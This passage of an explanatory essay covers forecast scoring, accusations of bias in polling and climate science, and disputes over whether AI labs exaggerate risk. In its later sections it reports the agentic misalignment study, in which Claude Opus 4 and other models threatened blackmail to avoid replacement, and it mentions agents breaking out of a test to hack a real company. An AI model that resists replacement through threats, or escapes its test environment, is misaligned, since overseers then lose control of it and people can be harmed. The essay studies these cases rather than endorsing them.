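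The Brier score also penalizes exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of some disaster is 10 percent but announces 30 percent to get attention. The forecaster should then expect a score of 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, which is worse than the 0.09 expected from an honest answer. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* expects to score *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. This discourages lying, but it doesn't stop forecasters from giving biased estimates they sincerely believe. To find those, we have to look at the direction of their errors.

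### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict. About 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance should occur. The table shows three invented forecasters who each made 20 predictions about alarming AI events, ten at 70 percent and ten at 30 percent.

| | Happened, of those given 70% | Happened, of those given 30% | Average Brier score | Alarming events expected and observed |
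|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.21 | 10 and 10 |
| Alarmist | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.23 | 10 and 5 |
| Clueless | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.29 | 10 and 10 |

The alarmist scores better than the clueless forecaster but is the only one whose errors tend to go in one direction. A critic who alleges bias should therefore check the number of events a forecaster expected against the number that occurred, as well as the score. If the alarmist's probabilities had been right and the events were independent, the chance of five or fewer occurring would have been only 1–2%.

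Events in AI are rarely independent. One technical breakthrough can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same month. A forecaster who failed to foresee it will miss all ten in the same direction, which is closer to one mistake than to ten.

### The unskewed polls

During the 2012 presidential campaign, many Republicans thought pollsters were favoring Barack Obama over Mitt Romney by interviewing too many Democrats. In a July poll that had Obama ahead by 51 percent to 41, for example, the Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of registered voters considered themselves Democrats and 25 percent Republicans. Dean Chambers's website, Unskewed Polls, reweighted published polls to match the more Republican electorate he expected.

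Small changes of this kind have large effects. Suppose nine in ten Democrats support Obama and nine in ten Republicans support Romney. If a poll has six points more Democrats than Republicans, reweighting it to equal numbers cuts Obama's lead by almost five points. Daily Kos (2012), a liberal site, reported with amusement that Chambers had Romney ahead by 11.

Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation and Election Polls in 2012* (2012) explained before the election why weighting polls to a preset party balance was a mistake. Pollsters can weight by age or race because they know the true proportions from the census, but party affiliation is an attitude that the poll is supposed to measure. When Pew interviewed the same voters twice within a month in 2008, 15 percent gave a different affiliation the second time. Fixing the party balance in advance largely determines each candidate's support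 before anyone is interviewed.

Obama won, as Nate Silver had forecast using ordinary polls, and exit polls found six points more Democrats than Republicans. "Nate Silver was right, and I was wrong," Chambers said (Daily Kos, *Unskewed Pollster Nate Silver Was Right And I Was Wrong*, 2012). He then hedged a little in his own column, writing that "depending on your point of view" his site had been proven wrong, a phrase that Outside the Beltway's *UnSkewed No More* found odd. Some conservatives had never believed him. Before the vote, a writer on the conservative site RedState had called his method "more alchemy than science," as the site's *Sometimes It Really Is Different This Time* (2012) recalls.

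The polls had in fact been biased toward Romney. Wang (2012), in *A final unskewing*, calculated that the final national polls had Obama ahead by 0.3 points on average, while he led by 2.7 in the count at that time, a bias of about 2.4 points. Wang also criticized two Colorado researchers who had forecast a comfortable Romney victory and then blamed Hurricane Sandy for their mistake. He estimated that the storm had moved opinion by at most a point.

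Chambers's idea had some merit in principle. Pew has since added a note saying that people's willingness to take surveys is now more closely linked to their politics, and that it weights by party, though in a different way. Chambers went wrong by using his own expectation as the target.

### Three presidential elections with the same lean

Polls in the next three presidential elections leaned toward the Democrats. The table shows the errors in the margin between the two parties, for polls of all offices in the final two weeks. The figures come from AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the pollsters' professional association.

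| Year | Average size of the error | Average lean toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

If each election's lean were a coin toss, three in a row would go the same way one time in four, so the pattern alone proves little. But AAPOR also identified causes for the 2024 error. Pollsters reached too few Republicans in Republican areas, overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters, and underestimated turnout among people who had not voted in 2020. They also failed to foresee that turnout would rise in counties that had backed Trump and fall in those that had backed Biden.

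Deliberate bias is a poor explanation for these errors. The lean nearly vanished in the midterms, when polls favored Democrats by 0.1 points in 2018 and Republicans by 0.6 in 2022. Pollsters who wanted Democrats to win would probably have skewed those polls too. AAPOR also tested whether firms had adjusted their 2024 results to match their competitors' and found no evidence that they had.

The more likely problem is that people who answer polls differ from people who don't. Straight Arrow News' *Inside America's political polling problem* (2026) reports that about one in three Americans answered pollsters' calls 30 years ago, and that fewer than one in 50 now respond to the New York Times. Accusations of bias may have made the polls more biased. AAPOR's review of the 2020 polls suggested that Trump's claims that polls were fake "could have transformed survey participation into a political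 act" that his strongest supporters refused to perform. In Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024), the polling expert Courtney Kennedy cautions that this would be hard to study. The same could happen to surveys of AI researchers if skeptics stop answering them because they think only doomers do.

Pollsters affiliated with the Republican Party were slightly more accurate in 2024. AAPOR explains that they may release Republican-friendly numbers in most elections, which makes them look accurate whenever other pollsters lean toward the Democrats. A forecaster with a fixed bias will sometimes be right, so a single success is weak evidence of skill. We need a record that includes surprises in both directions.

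### Old climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections made from 1970 onward with the temperatures recorded after each was published. Ten were consistent with what happened, four had projected too much warming and three too little. The errors were split almost evenly, whereas critics of climate science have long said that its models exaggerate warming.

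A climate projection depends on how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases and how much of them people will emit. Climate scientists can't be expected to foresee emissions, so Hausfather and colleagues also scored the response separately. They divided each projected temperature change by the projected change in forcing, the extra energy the planet absorbs because of human activity, in watts per square meter. Multiplying the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the implied warming from that doubling.

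Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from 1.5 watts per square metre of extra forcing, and the world warmed by 0.6 degrees with 1 watt. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in both cases, equivalent to 2.2 degrees per doubling of CO2, so the model's temperature response to forcing was correct. Judged by this ratio, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

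They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no change. The average was 69 percent, and one model from 1970 scored 91 percent, according to the Marshall Independent's *Climate simulations are mostly accurate, study finds* (2019). Some of this skill was luck, because several models from the 1970s responded too strongly to greenhouse gases but left out every gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes roughly canceled out.

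### Whether the record persuaded skeptics

The best-known critics did not change their minds. A few weeks before the study appeared, Curry (2019) had said in *Climate ‘limits’ and timelines* that early predictions of warming were too high. Her blog then published a reply by Ross McKitrick, who later wrote the Department of Energy's climate review with her and three others. McKitrick (2020) called the study interesting and valuable but argued that it showed little about whether the models were sound. After he removed the effects of El Niño and a volcanic eruption, the observed warming since 1988 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees per decade, compared with 0.28 in the climate scientist James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988. McKitrick also thought the study used the wrong kind of regression to compare warming with forcing. His own version did not show a significant difference between models and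 observations either, but its margins of error were so wide that he considered the record too short to test the models.

The critic in Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be* had written an op-ed saying that Hansen's forecast predicted too much warming. He complained that Hausfather's study corrected Hansen's overestimates of methane and other gases but not his overestimate of the cooling from sulfate pollution. His complaint is reasonable whether or not he was right about Hansen's model. Anyone who corrects for one error in a forecast should correct for every error of the same kind, including those that made the forecast look better. AI forecasters can avoid this argument by stating their conditions in advance, for example "if no law limits the size of training runs".

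These replies come from people with a public position to defend, and they don't show how ordinary skeptics reacted. No study seems to have tested whether a forecaster's track record makes skeptics believe the next forecast. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of attempts to reduce climate skepticism, includes one study in which showing the uncertainty of projections raised trust in science. In another, people who discussed climate scenarios in a forum softened their views but had returned to their old positions a year later.

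### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The largest scored set of forecasts on AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the AI experts gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave a 0.38 percent chance.

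The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

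| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better. Both groups underestimated AI progress, whereas a critic who thinks AI experts hype their field would expect the experts to overestimate it. However, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general.

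Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Anyone who cites a good track record should therefore report how well a simple formula would have done on the same questions.

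### Worried forecasters check their record

Since then, people on both sides of the dispute over AI have scored their own predictions. In a survey taken around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, forecast that year's AI progress. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

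| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
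| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI fell clearly short of these forecasts only on SWE-Bench Verified, and it beat them by a wide margin on hacking and revenue. If fear had inflated the forecasts, we would expect AI to have fallen short of them. The forecasters did overestimate how much the public would worry about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

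The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score on these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50 percent each time. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI deleted that category from its framework. A forecast about a company's behavior should name a fallback source in case the company stops publishing the information needed to score it.

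*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included many predictions for specific dates. In February 2026 its creators, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted.

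The 65 percent depends on how they averaged. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They reported all three figures but led with the lowest, and they also said that their expected dates for advanced AI had moved later during 2025. A group that only wanted to alarm people would probably not have led with the lowest figure or reported the later dates.

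In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR made ten predictions about what AI would achieve by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80 percent chance and the other five about 20 percent. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Models had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad.

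One of Cotra's 20 percent predictions was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write such a paper. Her forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.64 if it came true and 0.04 if it didn't, so her record depends heavily on whether "paper" means the mathematics or the writing. She could have avoided the problem by naming someone in January to judge the outcome.

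### Skeptics check theirs

Skeptics have graded their own forecasts too. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" means about 90 percent, he was well calibrated. But he gave no probabilities, and several predictions had no threshold, such as that profits from AI models would be "modest or nonexistent". Many also said that something dramatic would not happen within a year. For example, he predicted no human-level AI in 2025. That was a fair reply to Elon Musk, who had expected AI smarter than any person around the end of that year, but most forecasters who worry about AI would have agreed with Marcus.

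The two camps sometimes cite the same event as evidence for their views. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport treated AI agents' poor performance that year as a failure of the industry's predictions. The *AI 2027* forecasters counted it as a success for theirs, because they had written that agents would be unreliable and struggle to attract users. An event can help settle a dispute only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand.

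Marcus has a better test under way with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed that a panel of judges would decide whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage breaks even on average only if the chance of success is 10 in 11, or 91 percent. The terms therefore show how confident he was, which a promise of rapid progress would not have done.

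The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, keeps one of the longest public records of graded forecasts. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of its own, counting 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. It never changes a forecast's wording after publication, and it publishes a reason for each grade. It argues that a 48 percent hit rate is not the same as guessing, because most of the forecasts were about unlikely events. But the forecasts came without probabilities, so readers can't tell how many hits to expect. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside assessment of an essay that had predicted human-level AI by 2027. It found three major predictions on track, one wrong, and four open or too early to call. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

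### What near-term accuracy says about extinction

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use it. If it comes true, no one will be left to check, and a few years without extinction provide little evidence about whether it will. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration put the risk by 2100 at 20 percent. If someone made that forecast in 2023 and spread the risk evenly over the years, five years without a catastrophe should lower the estimate only to about 19 percent. A skeptic's estimate of 0.12 percent would barely change.

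People therefore look to shorter-term forecasts for clues about whom to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on intermediate questions that have clear answers, and comparing different types of forecasters. In the best direct test of this approach for extinction risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the institute could have missed a modest relationship, but for now neither camp can say that better forecasters agree with it.

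A good forecasting record supports the parts of a long-term argument that resemble the questions already scored. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a fair reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk where those depend on slow progress. It is not a reason to think that advanced AI would escape control, or that it would kill everyone if it did. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also points out that tournament questions are clearer than real situations. Someone good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into an unprecedented event.

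Forecasters can show this limit by publishing a probability for each step of their argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to run a company by 2035, a 30 percent chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 10 percent chance that losing control would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives a 1.8 percent chance of extinction by this path. If AI can run a company by 2035, the estimate should rise to 3 percent. That outcome would give some support to the first number but would not test the other two.

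## Announcing a result and answering its critics

A forecast may take years to be confirmed, but most people who publish an AI result have to defend it within hours, when it is too late to change the method. They can still choose who presents the result, when, and in what words, and how to answer people who call it propaganda. These choices can't make the result more accurate, though answering a critic well sometimes uncovers a mistake.

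### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

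Sacks made one claim about Anthropic's motives and another about the effects of its proposals. Outsiders can check only the claim about effects. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* noted that Clark called the attack "perplexing". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that the company's leaders were not faking their fears. He may well be right, but the company could still profit from fears its leaders sincerely hold.

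Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in Amodei (2025), *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Its most useful passage is about SB 53, a California bill that Anthropic had supported. The bill requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anyone can look up the threshold, which is good evidence against the claim that the bill hurts startups, but it doesn't show whether the bill favors Anthropic over other large companies.

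The rest of the statement was a weaker reply. Amodei said that Anthropic had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models. A conservative source was a shrewd choice for that audience, but the politics of a chatbot's answers have little to do with whether its maker exaggerates danger.

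Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, on a podcast where the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense" and that Amodei wrote a long post defending the company's approach to regulation. Sacks noticed that the post did not directly address Baker's claim. Amodei could have addressed it with a one-sentence denial.

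Amodei said that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then argued that a federal AI agency would make companies queue for approval of their models and would handicap the United States against China. This is a prediction about a policy, so people can debate it with evidence from other regulated industries. Kahn did so by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

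Critics on the other side have found better evidence for the charge than Sacks did. In October 2026 a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries about AI risk, thought in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that wanted weaker rules might well write such a bill, but so might one that wanted a single national standard, which Amodei had said a year earlier that he preferred.

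*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Agreement among three competitors makes it less likely that the warnings are one company's sales tactic, but all three could still gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

### Alarming results and product launches

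Sacks has also complained that Anthropic's alarming studies tend to coincide with its product launches. His main example is the test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic did reveal that result at a launch. It appeared in the 120-page system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the simulation, the model ran a fictional company's email and learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

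*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes headlines saying that Anthropic's model "will scheme", and a backlash from people who said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Goldman feared that other companies would respond by disclosing less. Publishing a safety report on the day a model is released is weak evidence of a publicity plan, because the report is most useful then and an honest company would choose the same day. The same article notes that critics attacked Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report weeks after the model's release, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report.

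A critic who suspects that a company times alarming studies to its model launches should count how many appear near one. Suppose the company launches eight models a year, and a study counts as near a launch if it appears within a week either way. The eight windows cover 120 days, or about a third of the year. If the company published four alarming studies on random dates, at least three would fall near a launch about 11 percent of the time, so three out of four is mildly suspicious. The critic also has to count the studies that came out between launches, which few people remember.

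Other coincidences are harder to explain by a reporting custom. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown in advanced AI development, released new flagship models and filed to go public. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News in September, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggested that the companies were seeking public favor before the midterm elections and their stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of extinction distracted from present dangers such as military AI.

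Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both are reasonable answers to "why now?", but the pause is better evidence because, unlike a press statement, it costs money.

Independent evaluators can avoid most accusations of political timing by announcing a publication schedule before they have results and keeping to it. If they choose a date because of a hearing or a bill, they should say so in the report. Readers will more readily accept that a group wanted lawmakers to see its work than that the timing was a coincidence.

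### What the blackmail test supports

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the full study, came out the month after the launch and covered 16 models from several companies. Researchers ran each model 100 times in each version of the scenario. These are the results for Claude Opus 4:

| What the model faced | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Replacement, and a company whose new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal | 96% |
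| Replacement only | 86% |
| Replacement and conflicting goals, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Neither replacement nor conflicting goals | 0% |

About a year later, Sacks attacked the study on television. Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as saying that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a headline. He said that their scenario made blackmail the only logical result, and that the AI was following instructions rather than scheming. He added that nobody had seen such behavior outside a test.

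He was largely right about the prompts. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reproduces a post in which Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, had written that he went through "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Anthropic's report also says the researchers revised the prompts to make bad behavior more likely and tried to close off alternatives. For example, they implied that the chief executive was unreachable and that colleagues had already failed to change the mind of the executive behind the replacement.

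But the researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, and more than a third of runs ended in blackmail even when the instructions forbade using personal affairs as leverage. Lynch also said he was shocked that prompts developed on Claude worked on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent. If the behavior had come only from hundreds of rounds of tuning on Claude, it should have been much rarer in the other models.

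The study does not measure how often models would attempt blackmail in real use. Anthropic said it knew of no real cases, and even *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, which defends such tests, calls for research on how likely the behavior is in the real world. In one variation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was being tested. This suggests that the artificial setting did not cause the blackmail, though a model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its behavior. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked a real company, which wasn't blackmail but is much harder to dismiss as contrived.

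Anthropic wrote that models "independently and intentionally" chose harm, which gave critics room to argue about whether software has intentions. A more defensible announcement would have given the conditions and the number together: "We built a fictional company in which blackmail looked like the model's only way to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 tried it in 96 of 100 runs. When we removed the threat and the conflict over goals, it never did." A journalist can still shorten that to "AI blackmails executive", but a reader who clicks through will find the answer to Sacks's main objection in the opening lines.

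In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's later account of what had gone wrong, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it carried over poorly to tasks in which the model acts on its own. In the blackmail scenario, they think, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. This supports part of what Sacks said, since the drama of the scenario did matter. They also reported a weakness that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on similar scenarios, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

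### What a word count can show

In June 2026 the Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation and safety in Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements, social media posts and articles from that year, including those of their chief executives. Digital Today reports that Anthropic used such words 5 times per 1,000 words and OpenAI 0.6 times.

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 336 | 30 |
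| safeguard | 121 | 33 |
| vulnerability | 128 | 10 |

The count is good evidence that Anthropic mentions risk about eight times as often as its main competitor, OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic exaggerates, because the same gap would appear if Anthropic were accurate and OpenAI were playing the danger down. Some of the words are also ambiguous. "Safeguard," for example, often appears in reassuring sentences. Anthropic spent much of the spring announcing that its Mythos model could find software vulnerabilities, so many of the 128 uses probably described what the product could do.

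A more informative count would record whether each warning makes a claim that could turn out false and, later, whether the claim turned out false. Comparing Anthropic's language in launch weeks with its language in other weeks would directly test the complaint about timing.

The count appeared just after the US government had barred foreigners from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, on security grounds. Yann LeCun, a longtime critic, said Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". The ban fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic's warnings were a clever strategy, since they helped to justify a rule that shut the company out of foreign markets for a while. A strategy can backfire, but anyone who still believes the warnings were one should explain why it did.

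### Who should speak

Company leaders are currently poor messengers. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials see the current AI chief executives as a growing political liability. The obvious alternative for announcing an evaluation is the researcher who ran it, and survey experiments offer some evidence about how that researcher's politics would affect people's response to the result.

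Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose social media posts, based on real ones, ranged from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Participants found the politically neutral scientists the most credible. The researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

| Scientist's posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
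|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

These averages hide large differences between audiences. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones. Neutrality is therefore the safest choice for a general audience, but not always the best one for a particular faction. A further test surveyed 135 journalists, who decide what many readers hear about. They rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones. They also rated Democratic scientists 5 percent less credible, but that difference could easily have been chance.

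In the earlier experiment with an invented climate scientist, arguing for a policy did little harm to the scientist's credibility unless the policy was nuclear power. Showing which party you support seems to reduce trust more than recommending policy in your own field. An AI evaluator can probably recommend mandatory testing without losing much trust, but would be unwise to post about the midterms from the same account.

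Institutions can also lose trust by taking political sides. Before the 2020 presidential election, several scientific journals endorsed Joe Biden or criticized Donald Trump. In an experiment with 2,975 Americans, some people read an article about one of these publications, and others read the same article with the publication's political statement added. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that learning of the statement lowered trust in scientists, journals and science as a whole. The effect was small, was strongest among conservatives, and appeared again in a sample of 1,000. If an evaluation institute endorsed a candidate, people would probably trust its next benchmark slightly less, even though the scores would be the same.

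Putting conservative scientists forward may not be enough to win over conservatives. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (Gligorić et al., 2025), a registered report with 7,800 Americans, found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did in most fields. It also tested five short interventions designed to raise conservatives' trust, and all of them failed. Some showcased conservative scientists, and others showed how scientific results agreed with conservative beliefs, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. Bastiaan Rutjens, the senior author, said that changing such attitudes would take stronger and more personal efforts.

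Conservative messengers were more successful in two climate studies. In 2018 the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs reported that corrections of climate misinformation persuaded people most when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's apparent interest. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported a field experiment in two competitive congressional districts. A month of online videos, with speakers such as the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, made Republicans several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, harmful and caused by people.

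It is easier to persuade someone that a particular statement is true than to make them like scientists. Gligorić and colleagues used one brief message to try to change how people felt about scientists in general, which is an old and stable attitude, whereas the climate studies tried to change beliefs about one claim, and the videos ran for a month.

A messenger who says something unexpected for their side also provides stronger evidence than one who merely belongs to the right group. Suppose a listener thinks a warning has a 30 percent chance of being true. A campaigner would repeat it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent if it were false, so hearing it from the campaigner raises the listener's estimate only to 39 percent. A politician whose party dislikes the warning would repeat it 40 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent if it were false, so hearing it from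 the politician raises the estimate from 30 to 77 percent. A profile of a conservative scientist who makes no surprising claim doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

Shared politics can affect trust even when people know nothing else about the source. Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, described an unnamed research institute to 199 Americans as either liberal or conservative. Conservatives trusted the liberal institute's scientists less than liberals did, and the conservative institute's scientists more. A new AI institute may therefore quickly gain a political reputation from its first few press releases and have trouble losing it.

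The best messenger for an AI result is probably someone the doubters already listen to, who has examined the work and did not expect its conclusion. Even that person's endorsement may not persuade many of them. When Richard Muller came to accept global warming, few other skeptics followed, partly because most of them were arguing about something other than the temperature record.

### A sequence for replying

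Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for answering a charge of bias, so the one given here is based on the cases and on experiments that tested parts of it. Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, reviewed 124 studies of trust in science and concluded that scientists' perceived integrity is pivotal. Some of those studies measured only associations, but the conclusion fits the advice to begin by admitting what is true.

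A reply to a critic should first concede whatever the critic has right. A spokesperson who denied that the blackmail researchers had revised their prompts hundreds of times would have lost the argument as soon as someone found Lynch's post. The concession has to concern the charge itself. In August 2026 Amodei said "the most accurate criticism" was that AI companies had not yet delivered their promised benefits, which may be true but did not address the charge of regulatory capture.

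The next step is to restate the charge about motive as a claim that someone can check. "You want to crush startups" becomes "this bill puts costs on startups", which can be answered by pointing to the bill's exemption for them. "You time your scares" can be checked by tallying publication dates. It helps to ask the critic whether the restatement is fair, since people rightly resent having their objection swapped for an easier one.

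Researchers can say in advance what would change their minds and ask their critics to do the same. Sacks's remark that nobody had seen blackmail outside a test would be a good subject for a forecast. Both sides could give a probability that, by a fixed date, an outside investigator will confirm a case in which an AI system in ordinary use threatened someone to avoid replacement.

If a critic finds a mistake, the researchers should correct it where the original claim appeared, with the same prominence, and show the old number next to the new one. A quiet change to a web page looks like concealment, and it doesn't reach people who have already repeated the error.

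It makes sense to stop replying once a critic will not accept any test. Until then, it helps to stay polite, because in Kim's experiments people paid less attention to unwelcome information after researchers had insulted or provoked them. The reply is mostly for onlookers, who need one clear answer rather than a long argument.

The institute with the office benchmark could take all of these steps. Suppose it announces that an AI model beat office workers by 12 points, and a columnist named Graham writes, "Another scare study from people who want AI banned. They rigged the tasks and rushed it out before the Senate hearing."

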